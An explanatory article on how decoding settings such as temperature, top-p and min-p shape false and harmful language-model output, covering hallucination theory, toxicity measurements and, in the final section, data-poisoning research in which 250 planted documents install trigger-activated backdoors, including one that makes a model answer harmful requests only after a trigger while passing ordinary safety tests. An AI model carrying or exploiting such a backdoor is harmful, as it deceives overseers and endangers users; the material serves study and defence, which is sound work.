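# False and harmful text from sampling in language models, and what decoding settings change

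## How a language model turns probabilities into text

Chatbots, search summaries and coding assistants all run on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. The model computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A second procedure, called decoding, then picks one piece. Decoding usually involves chance, so a model given the same question twenty times can produce nineteen sound answers and one that is false or dangerous. Developers, and sometimes users, can change the settings that govern this chance, such as temperature, the best known. Whether a change makes false or harmful answers rarer depends on how probable those answers are under the model compared with the alternatives.

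### One token at a time

The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. A model works with a fixed vocabulary of them, which Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts at the order of 10,000 to 100,000 entries. For each token $v$ the model computes a score $z_v$, known as a logit, from everything written so far. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

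$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, even if it would be absurd in context. $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the distribution that the model learned. A lower $T$ shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and a higher $T$ makes the probabilities more even. Raising each $T = 1$ probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the same distribution.

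Decoding selects one token from this distribution and appends it to the text. The model then computes a new distribution for the lengthened text, and the loop runs until decoding selects a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before it:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

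The sampling loop has no step that erases earlier tokens. If an answer opens with "The treaty, signed in 1874", every later token depends on that date, even if it is wrong, just as it depends on the user's question. The model can add a correction later, but the original date stays in the context.

A probability of 0.7 on a token is an estimate that the token follows such a passage about 70% of the time in text like the training text. Aboulalaâ writes that high probability means "typical, not correct". The probabilities don't measure truth, and false sentences can be typical too.

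### Rules for picking a token

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which "Paris" has probability 0.92 after "The capital of France is", so greedy decoding writes "Paris" every time. In practice, temperature 0 means greedy decoding. The formula divides by the temperature $T$, so $T$ cannot be exactly zero, but the top token's probability approaches one as $T$ approaches zero.

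Choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable text, because a less probable token can lead to a much more probable sentence. To look for more probable texts, beam search keeps $B$ partial texts, extends each with candidate next tokens, and retains the $B$ extensions with the highest total log-probability.

Plain sampling draws the next token at random from the full $T = 1$ distribution. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line segment on which each token has a piece as long as its probability. The next token is the one whose piece the dart hits. On average, a token with probability 0.45 is chosen 45% of the time, and a token with probability 0.001 is chosen once in a thousand throws.

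Truncation sampling deletes the small pieces before the throw and stretches the remaining ones to fill the segment. Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set $V$ of tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total $p$:

$$\sum_{v \in V} P(v) \ge p$$

Min-p, which Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Turning Up the Heat*, keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction $b$ of the leader's:

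$$P(v) \ge b \cdot \max_u P(u)$$

Top-k keeps the same number of tokens whether one candidate dominates or hundreds are plausible. The other two rules keep few tokens when one dominates and many when the distribution is flat.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Their prompt explains what causes a rainbow and ends with "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of", and the model has to supply the next token. The figures in the table are percentages, and the last two rows show the results of applying truncation after temperature.

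| Setting | "light" | "sunlight" | "water" | "sunshine" | "a" | "moisture" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $T = 1$ | 98.3 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $T = 3$ | 34.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| $T = 3$, then top-p | 38.2 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| $T = 3$, then min-p | 80.9 | 19.1 | removed | removed | removed | removed |

At $T = 1$, "light" is about 76 times as probable as "sunlight". At $T = 3$, the ratio falls to the cube root of 76, or about 4.2. Top-p at 0.9 divides the probability of each remaining token by roughly 0.9. Min-p with $b = 0.1$ sets the cutoff at 3.44%, a tenth of the top token's 34.4%, and removes "water", which is just below it.

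At $T = 1$, "water", which makes the sentence false, has the same 0.1% probability as "sunshine", which leaves it true. At $T = 3$, "water" is slightly more probable. A rule that uses only probabilities therefore cannot keep "sunshine" and drop "water".

A temperature of 3 is far outside ordinary use. Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to a temperature of 1.0, that DeepSeek documents 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, and that several leading models now reject any setting but the default. Temperature is usually applied before truncation, so it can change which tokens a truncation rule removes. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) argues that top-k, top-p and min-p are all extremely sensitive to temperature and proposes another rule, so the choice of truncation method remains unsettled.

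### Why decoding involves chance

A language model that always takes the most likely continuation can get stuck repeating a phrase in open-ended writing, as Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They prompted GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with the opening words of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a continuation as stuck if it ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding got stuck in 73.66% of cases and beam search with 16 partial texts in 28.94%. The rate was 0.22% for plain sampling, 0.36% for top-p at 0.95, and 0.28% for the human originals.

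This happens partly because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one, as Holtzman and colleagues found, so a method that always takes the top token cannot break out of the loop. More generally, the most probable result can be an atypical one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of decoding methods by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 51% of the time. The single most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is not a typical result. Similarly, human writers regularly make mildly unlikely choices, so the most probable text looks nothing like what they write.

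Plain sampling had the opposite problem, producing text that was less probable under the model than human text and often incoherent. One continuation about stranded whales included a non-existent animal, the "umidauda". Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail, the tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability at a given step but whose combined probability is too high. Aboulalaâ calculates that if the tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token text will almost certainly contain at least one tail token and will contain 15 on average. The "sunshine" example shows that some tail tokens are plausible, so counting them all as implausible overstates the problem, but the calculation explains why developers adopted truncation.

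Truncation also has some theoretical support. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has "nonzero true probability". "True" refers to the real distribution of language, which includes false statements, so the guarantee does not cover factual accuracy. The 2019 experiment did not measure accuracy either. Its human raters judged how typical a passage seemed, and its other measures covered repetition, diversity and likelihood. Sampling with truncation did best on fluency and variety, but nobody had yet studied its effect on accuracy.

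### Base models and post-trained models

GPT-2 is a base model, which means its developers trained it only to predict text. A base model may answer a question, or it may add more questions as if continuing an exam paper. The assistants most people use are post-trained models, which are base models that developers have trained further to follow instructions and decline some requests.

One common form of post-training uses a reward $r$, a score for how much people would like answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In the idealised case, which both Aboulalaâ and Welleck and colleagues set out, the new distribution is the old one reweighted:

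$$P_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. Answers with a low reward become less likely, but if the reward is finite and $\beta$ is above zero, the factor never reaches zero, so a bad answer that was possible before training remains possible after it. Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula is still a good first description of a model trained to refuse, in which unwanted answers are improbable but not impossible.

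Post-training also concentrates probability on fewer continuations, so decoding settings tend to matter less. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), moving from near-greedy settings to high temperatures typically changed the performance of post-trained models by less than 10%, compared with as much as 31% for base models. A temperature effect measured on a base model may therefore be much weaker in a chatbot. The concentration also worsens calibration, the match between the probabilities a model assigns to events and how often those events occur. Aboulalaâ describes post-trained models as overconfident because their probabilities sharpen without a matching gain in accuracy.

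### False text and harmful text

A hallucination is fluent output that is false, or that the source given to the model does not support. Some hallucinations contradict a source, as when a model summarises a court ruling and names the losing side as the winner. Others are invented, as when the data scientist Teresa Kubacka asked ChatGPT about a "cycloidal inverted electromagnon", a phrase she had made up, and it replied with an explanation and plausible citations. Researchers use questions like hers to measure a model's fabrication rate, the share of questions about non-existent things to which it gives a specific answer. "Hallucination" is the standard term, though some researchers dislike it because it implies that a program can perceive things.

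From here on, "harmful content" means toxic text such as insults, slurs and threats; answers that help someone do serious harm, such as working instructions for a weapon; and code or links that harm whoever uses them. Falsehood and harm only partly overlap. Weapon instructions are dangerous because they are accurate, and a wrong birth date in a biography rarely hurts anyone. A made-up software package can be both false and harmful if an attacker has registered its name and a programmer installs it.

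### Tail errors and top-choice errors

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.96 and "Sydney" 0.02 as the next token (the numbers are invented). Greedy decoding answers correctly every time, while plain sampling writes "Sydney" about once in fifty tries. "Sydney" is then a tail error, meaning a false or harmful continuation that appears because decoding drew an unlikely token.

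The second model gives "Sydney" 0.60 and "Canberra" 0.35, perhaps because so much text mentions Sydney and Australia together. Greedy decoding is then wrong every time. This is a top-choice error, a false or harmful continuation that the model gives the highest probability. Plain sampling does better here because it produces "Canberra" about a third of the time.

Greedy decoding turns the second model's likely error into a certain one. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (Candussio, 2026) warns that sampling risks incorrect or nonsensical output, "a problem which is not present in *greedy decoding*". That is right for the first model on this question, but wrong for the second.

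The two categories are the ends of a range. A false answer with probability 0.40, just behind a true one at 0.45, is neither the top choice nor far out in the tail. Longer answers are even harder to classify, because a single unlikely draw can lead to a false paragraph made almost entirely of likely tokens. Once the first model has drawn "Sydney", for example, it may go on to describe the parliament buildings on Sydney Harbour, and every token of that description may be the most probable one given the earlier mistake.

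## Why a model trained on true text still produces false statements

A model trained only on true sentences would still produce false ones, because any training corpus is a sample and leaves facts out. How often this happens depends on how much the corpus left out, which statisticians can estimate from the corpus itself. Models also pick up falsehoods from their training text. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth, a model trained on them will probably repeat it too.

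### Estimating what the corpus left out

Suppose birthdays are mentioned in text at random, with famous people's mentioned often and obscure people's rarely, and a training corpus contains $n$ of these mentions. The missing mass is the probability that the next mention gives the birthday of someone whose birthday was not among those $n$.

The missing mass depends on facts outside the corpus, so nobody can measure it directly. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 based on an idea of Alan Turing's, approximates it from the corpus alone as the share of the $n$ mentions whose fact appears exactly once.

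To see why this works, take a fact that each mention has probability $q$ of stating. The chance that all $n$ mentions omit it is $(1-q)^n$, so it adds $q(1-q)^n$ to the expected missing mass. The chance that it appears exactly once is $nq(1-q)^{n-1}$, and dividing by $n$ gives its contribution to the estimate. Summed over all facts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{missing mass}] = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^n \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{estimate}] = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)^{n-1}$$

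The two sums differ only by a factor of $1-q_i$ in each term. For rare facts that factor is almost one, and for common facts both terms are close to zero. In any one corpus the estimate is usually within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the true missing mass, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The estimate is based on mentions rather than people. If 80 of 100 mentions are about ten celebrities and the other 20 are each about a different obscure person, the estimate is 20%, even though 20 of the 30 people appear only once.

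### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used the missing mass to derive a lower limit on false output. They consider "factoids", plausible statements that may be true or false, such as the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. They deliberately assume favorable conditions: each training document states at most one factoid, every factoid in the training data is true, and the model generates text without a prompt that could induce errors.

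The result depends mainly on two further assumptions. False factoids must vastly outnumber true ones, by a factor of at least $e^s$. The facts must also be arbitrary, meaning that, given the training data, all unseen factoids are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency in real text. This excludes arithmetic, because a model can learn the rule and apply it to new sums.

Calibration here applies to whole facts rather than tokens. A model is calibrated if the factoids that it generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in real text. The miscalibration, $\mathrm{Mis}$, runs from 0 to 1 and measures the departure from this. For any training method, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the probability $g(H)$ that the model generates a false factoid satisfies

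$$g(H) \ge \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the Good-Turing estimate. The last two terms are usually small. With a million false factoids for each true one, a million training documents and 99% confidence, they come to 0.0003 and 0.0062.

Suppose the missing mass is 20%, meaning that a fifth of future mentions will state facts absent from the corpus. A calibrated model must then give unseen factoids about 20% of its probability in total, because if it gave all of it to the facts it had seen, those would appear more often in its output than in real text. Nothing in the training data separates the true unseen factoids from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

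This lower limit on the rate of false statements cannot be raised much. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs a random unseen factoid with probability $\widehat{MF}$ and a random memorised fact the rest of the time. The model would be useless for writing, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and its output is false with probability at most $\widehat{MF}$.

The result depends heavily on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about lunches describe a lunch that no other post mentions, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Titles of academic papers, by contrast, reappear in reference lists, indexes and their authors' CVs, so the theorem does not explain invented citations, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be responsible for those. They also concede that real documents contain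 many overlapping facts, which might push the minimum hallucination rate below their bound. The theorem assumes error-free training data, so filtering false documents out of a corpus would not remove the cause it describes.

### Generating compared with judging

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to cover prompts, "I don't know" answers and all kinds of errors. It compares writing a statement with a task that seems easier, judging whether a given statement is valid.

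Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors. The judging test draws half its items from real text, assumed to be all valid, and half at random from $\mathcal{E}$. Any language model can serve as the judge, accepting a statement if its probability under the model is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then

$$\text{generation error} \ge 2 \times \text{judging error} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \kappa$$

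Here $\kappa$ is a calibration gap, the difference between the share of real text that the judge accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts.

The bound follows from the two ways the judge can fail. Suppose it accepts a fraction $a$ of the false statements. Each of these has a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they make up at least a fraction $a$ of the model's output. Suppose it also rejects a fraction $r$ of real text. Then at least $r-\kappa$ of the model's output must also fall below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that output, because each has a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less, and the rest is false. Adding the two parts gives an error rate of at least $a + r$ minus the corrections $\kappa$ and $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$. Since the test is half real text and half false statements,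 the judging error is $(a+r)/2$, which explains the factor of two in the bound.

Ordinary training tends to make $\kappa$ small. If the probabilities above the threshold were collectively too high or too low, rescaling them would improve the model's score on the training objective, so training that reaches an optimum should already have rescaled them. Kalai and colleagues support this with OpenAI's calibration charts for GPT-4, which show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained version was less so. The charts don't cover calibration over everything a model might write, which is hard to measure.

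The comparison with judging also explains errors that don't come from missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word has only one. Spelling follows a rule, so the model failed because it was a poor fit for the task, not because it lacked a fact. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and answered correctly. V3's consistent errors suggest that its most likely answer was wrong, and that more conservative sampling would not have fixed the problem.

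### If 20% of birthdays appear once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the newer analysis gives a version of the Good-Turing bound that covers questions and answers. With 99% probability,

$$\text{error} \ge sr - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \kappa$$

The singleton rate $sr$ is the share of the $N$ training examples that give the only answer to their question, not counting "I don't know" as an answer. Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so $|\mathcal{E}| = 364$.

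With a singleton rate $sr$ of 0.20 and 100 million training examples, the corrections come to about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated base model must answer at least 18% of birthday questions wrongly. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate to roughly the singleton rate, here at most 20.1%. With only a million examples, the second correction grows to 0.118 and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to under 8%. Their figure of "at least 20%" for this singleton rate is therefore the limit for a very large corpus.

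The 20% is an average over questions, with each person asked about as often as they appear in the training text. The error rate varies between people, and a large model seldom errs on Einstein's birthday because it appears so often. The errors need not be about the people who appear once, since a model could memorise all of those dates. Singletons are used only to estimate how many questions concern people who never appear. For those people, the training data gives no reason to prefer one date over another, so a guess is wrong 364 times in 365. Multiplying 20% by 364/365 gives an error rate of 19.9%.

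Adam Kalai's birthday seems to be such a case. He and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for it three times, telling the model to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

### Testing the singleton prediction

The training data of commercial models is mostly secret, so researchers have tested the theory on small models whose data they control. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, began with bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records drawn with repetition from the database IMDb. Each record listed an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They set the singleton rate by changing how unevenly the records repeated, and counted an output as a hallucination if it matched no true record.

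As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The direction agrees with the theory, but the slope is only one half. This is still consistent with the theorem, because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which rose along with the singleton rate. However, the singleton rate alone is a poor predictor of the exact hallucination rate. Miao and Kearns found that the numerical relationship varied so much between kinds of model that they treated the bound as a guide and did not check it strictly.

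They then fine-tuned four older neural models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies, and also deliberately raised miscalibration by repeating some training examples. With the smallest model, T5-Small, and a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Accuracy at recalling facts when prompted stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving under normal training.

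The result held only partly in both GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. Late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%.

Miao and Kearns think repetition works by moving probability onto facts the model has learned well, so that sampling lands less often in the uncertain tail. If so, repetition acts like a lower temperature, except that the change comes from training, is permanent, and favours the repeated facts. They warn that such a model may produce those facts too often.

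In the biography experiment, the recall test used the model's most likely completion of a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is", while the hallucination test used freely generated text. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other, so accuracy under greedy decoding is a poor predictor of how often sampled text is false.

### Giving up calibration

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that making a model miscalibrated is not enough to avoid false statements within the framework of the original theorem, which applies to calibrated models. They say a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements absent from its training data, and call the total probability of those statements, $g(U)$, its innovation rate.

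One direction is immediate. If all the training data is true, every false statement must be new, so a model that hallucinates also innovates. For the other direction, let $K$ be the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ the number of unseen ones. A model that innovates will then hallucinate with probability at least $1-K/|U|$, which is why they describe innovation as "an almost characterization" of hallucination. Their result on rates is more informative. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

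$$g(H) \ge g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{\delta|U|}\right)$$

If there are a million unseen statements for every true one, then with 99% confidence at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false. The formula does not include calibration. A model might spread its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of which are false. It might instead concentrate its probability on one, but the data does not indicate which unseen statements are true, so that one is almost certainly false. The proof of a related bound covers these two cases in turn.

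The new bound also does not depend on corpus size. Under the weaker of two sets of assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound had an error term that grew with the corpus and eventually made the bound uninformative, so it did not rule out that enough data would end hallucination. More data can still help by making unseen facts rarer, but it does not improve the model's guesses about them.

The word "almost" allows few exceptions here, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. The framework counts as facts only statements that the source of the training data could produce, and it treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. A model that combines two known facts into a correct third one, or works out a new sum, does not fit this description. The yes-or-no version of the result is also uninformative for an ordinary language model, because softmax gives every string some probability.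 Every such model therefore innovates, and the amount is what matters.

Das and Srivastava trained models on about 2,350 short customer reviews to predict each word from the previous one to six words. The share of output absent from the training data closely tracked the share that a human and four language models rejected. But the judges decided whether a text could be a review, which tests coherence more than truth. In a second experiment with invented biographical records, the two shares were identical, as the researchers expected for data with no pattern to learn. Whether the link holds in modern models is still unknown.

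### Errors and variety

A model that only repeats true training text makes no false statements, but it is not much use. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies this trade-off in a different theoretical setting. A generator sees more and more examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of valid strings, and must produce new strings from that set without being told when it makes a mistake.

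Suppose the examples so far are 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the language could be either all even numbers or only the powers of two. A generator that continues with only powers of two, such as 32, 64 and 128, will never make an error, because these are valid in both languages. But if the language is all even numbers, it will miss 6, 10, 12 and most of the others. A generator that writes 6 covers more of the even numbers but makes an error if the language is only the powers of two.

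An example outside the powers of two, such as 6, would settle this case. For many richer collections of languages, no number of examples is enough, and any generator that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid strings or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Researchers call the second failure "mode collapse". A model with this problem may write correct text that repeats the same few subjects and forms.

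*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, a follow-up from July 2026, allows the generator a fixed rate of error rather than none. For every such rate, it gives a collection of languages that a generator can handle at that rate but no lower. A similar hierarchy holds when the generator must also cover a given proportion of the language. It is still unclear when allowing more errors lets a generator produce more variety. These results concern what is possible with unlimited examples and computing time, so they don't measure the trade-off in a chatbot. They do show that in some settings the trade-off is inherent in the task rather than a result of bad engineering.

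### What the theorem implies for decoding

The bound applies to the distribution that produces the text. With plain sampling at $T=1$, this is the model's own distribution, which training pushes towards calibration. Greedy decoding, truncation and temperatures other than 1 change the distribution, and the result can be so miscalibrated that the bound is uninformative.

A calibrated model might give 1,000 memorised facts a probability of 0.08% each and spread the remaining 20% over ten million unseen statements. Deleting every statement with a probability below 0.001% removes all the unseen statements, so the model can state only the 1,000 memorised facts, and everything it writes is true. The theorem still holds, because the memorised facts now make up 100% of the output instead of 80%, which makes the miscalibration 0.2 and lowers the minimum hallucination rate from 20% to zero.

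Real samplers remove individual tokens rather than whole statements, which makes false statements much harder to prevent. Suppose a user asks a model for the birthday of someone absent from its training data, and the model begins its answer with a month. If it has no information about the date, each of the 12 months has a probability of about 8%. Min-p with $b=0.1$ removes none of them, because none falls below a tenth of the highest probability. Top-p at 0.9 removes one month, which is as likely as any other to be correct. Changing the temperature has no effect, because equal probabilities remain equal at every $T$. Greedy decoding picks whichever date has a slightly higher probability, and that date is wrong 364 times in 365.

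Greedy decoding also makes a guess harder to notice. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which showed that it was guessing. Under greedy decoding, a user could ask three times and get the same false date each time.

Decoding can therefore help with facts the model has learned, when the right answer is likely but sampling would occasionally miss it. It cannot supply a fact that the training data lacked. Kalai and Vempala regard consulting a database during generation as a sensible remedy, because the model can then look the fact up. Das and Srivastava treat a searchable collection as an extension of the training data and point out that a model may still go beyond the extended data.

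### Saying "I don't know"

A model does not have to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that answers what it can from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but their bound implies that it is badly calibrated, because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. Few users would object to this miscalibration.

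A decoder can select "I don't know" only if the model makes it likely enough, and ordinary text seldom trains a base model to do so, because people who don't know a birthday seldom write about it. The choice of decoding method can still matter when abstaining is slightly more likely than any single answer. As an invented example, suppose "I" (the start of "I don't know") has a probability of 10% and the 12 months share the remaining 90%, at 7.5% each. Greedy decoding abstains every time, while plain sampling gives a date nine times out of ten. If "I" has a probability of 5% instead, each month has about 7.9%, and greedy decoding always gives a date.

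Post-training could make a model more likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, since earlier studies that Kalai and colleagues cite found that models' internal activations carry information about whether an answer is correct. Yet post-trained models still give confident false answers, and the researchers attribute much of this to how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the researchers examined, nine graded this way, and only WildBench could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

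"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At $t=0.9$ the penalty is nine points, so an answer has a positive expected score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. The table gives the expected score of an answer under both schemes. "I don't know" scores zero in each.

| Chance of being right | Accuracy only | Threshold of 0.9 |
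| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −8.97 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −4.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The claim about incentives has weaker support than the claim about base models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* supports it with a short proof and the survey of benchmarks, but not with an experiment showing that new scoring rules reduce false answers. In a summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but says they encourage guessing. *Nature* published the argument after peer review in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

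## How rare harmful text in the training data reaches the output, and what filtering removes

Missing facts explain many of the false statements that models write, but little of the harmful text. A model usually learns slurs, dangerous instructions and malicious links from pages in its training data. Such pages make up a small share of most corpora, and developers filter out some of them before training. But that share is an average over all topics, and it can be higher among the pages related to a particular request.

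### When 0.1% overall is 40% on one topic

Imagine a corpus of a million web pages, 1,000 of them malicious. A page picked at random is malicious with probability 0.1%. Ten of the million pages explain where to find the driver for a discontinued label printer, and four of those ten link to a download that installs malware. Bayes' rule gives the share that matters to someone who owns the printer:

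$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{printer})=\frac{P(\text{printer}\mid\text{malicious})\,P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{printer})}=\frac{0.004\times 0.001}{0.00001}=0.4$$

A language model's probabilities are conditional in the same way, because the model computes each one from the text so far. Once the prompt mentions the printer, the ten pages about it affect those probabilities far more than the other 999,990 pages do, however clean those are.

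A real model's probability can differ from 40% because the model doesn't calculate it by counting pages. The model also learns from pages about other printers, most of which may link to the manufacturer, and post-training can make a suspicious link less likely. For this request, though, 40% is probably much closer to the truth than 0.1%.

The effect of the decoding method then depends on the other six pages. If all six give the same correct address, the malicious link is the less likely answer, but plain sampling still produces it about two times in five. If the six are split evenly between three correct addresses and the four malicious pages agree on one link, that link becomes a top-choice error, with a probability of 40% against 20% for each correct address.

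Small details of a prompt can change which training pages influence the output. In *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, mostly of base models, Chang and Bergen (2023) concluded that slight changes in wording can lead to false or offensive text.

### Toxic text from harmless prompts

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) scored text with Perspective API, an automated service trained on online comments. They counted a text as toxic if it scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities. In an open replica of the corpus, 2.1% were toxic. At least 63,000 of GPT-2's roughly 8 million training documents had also been linked in communities that Reddit later banned or restricted.

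The researchers then generated texts of up to 20 tokens from five base models, using top-p sampling at 0.9. With no prompt, every model produced a toxic text within 100 attempts on average. They also gave the models about 99,000 sentence openings from the web, 77,000 of them non-toxic, and sampled 25 continuations of each. For a non-toxic opening, the chance of at least one toxic continuation ranged from 44% to 60% across the models.

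Those percentages are for 25 attempts, so they overstate the risk of a single one. If each text is toxic with probability $p$, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is $1-(1-p)^{25}$, which can be solved for $p$. When prompts differ in risk, the solution is a minimum for the average. For the small version of GPT-2 that Gehman and colleagues tested, the results are:

| Prompt | At least one toxic text in 25 | Implied rate per text |
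| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33% | about 1.6% |
| Non-toxic | 48% | at least 2.6% |
| Toxic | 88% | at least 8.1% |

The unprompted rate is in the same range as the toxic share of the corpus, though they are not directly comparable because the rate counts short snippets and the corpus share counts whole documents. A toxic prompt raises the rate about fivefold or more. All three rows use the same model and sampler, so the increase comes entirely from the prompt.

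More than a third of the "non-toxic" openings must be the clean first halves of toxic sentences, because Gehman and colleagues deliberately chose half of their sentences from those that scored as toxic overall, then cut each sentence in two. Some openings ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of", and the original writer had followed it with an obscenity. An ordinary user would probably see toxic text less often than the table implies, but these openings show how a harmless phrase can make an unpleasant continuation likely.

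The model CTRL accepts a control token that sets the style of its output. With no prompt, CTRL in Wikipedia style was much less toxic than the other models. That style gave little protection once a prompt led the text away from it, and CTRL's toxicity rate for non-toxic prompts was 44%, close to GPT-2's 48%.

These results come from base models from 2018 to 2020, and the scoring service makes mistakes. When the researchers checked 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, they agreed with the service on 80. Post-trained assistants produce far less toxic text in ordinary use, and these results don't show how decoding settings change their rate.

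### How few documents an attacker needs

An attacker can create the printer situation on purpose by choosing a phrase that hardly anyone else uses and planting documents that contain it in the training data. Planting documents to change what a model does is called data poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many documents this takes.

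Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after the trigger. To test for it, they sampled text at temperature 1 with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. A perplexity increase of 50 indicated noticeably broken text.

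The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

This may be because adding clean text lowers the overall share of poisoned documents but not their share among documents containing the trigger. If the trigger appears only in poisoned documents, that second share is 100% whatever the size of the corpus. The model still needs enough examples to learn the association, which would explain why 100 documents were too few.

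In a second experiment, the researchers gave an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. In a third experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The model still refused the same requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the change.

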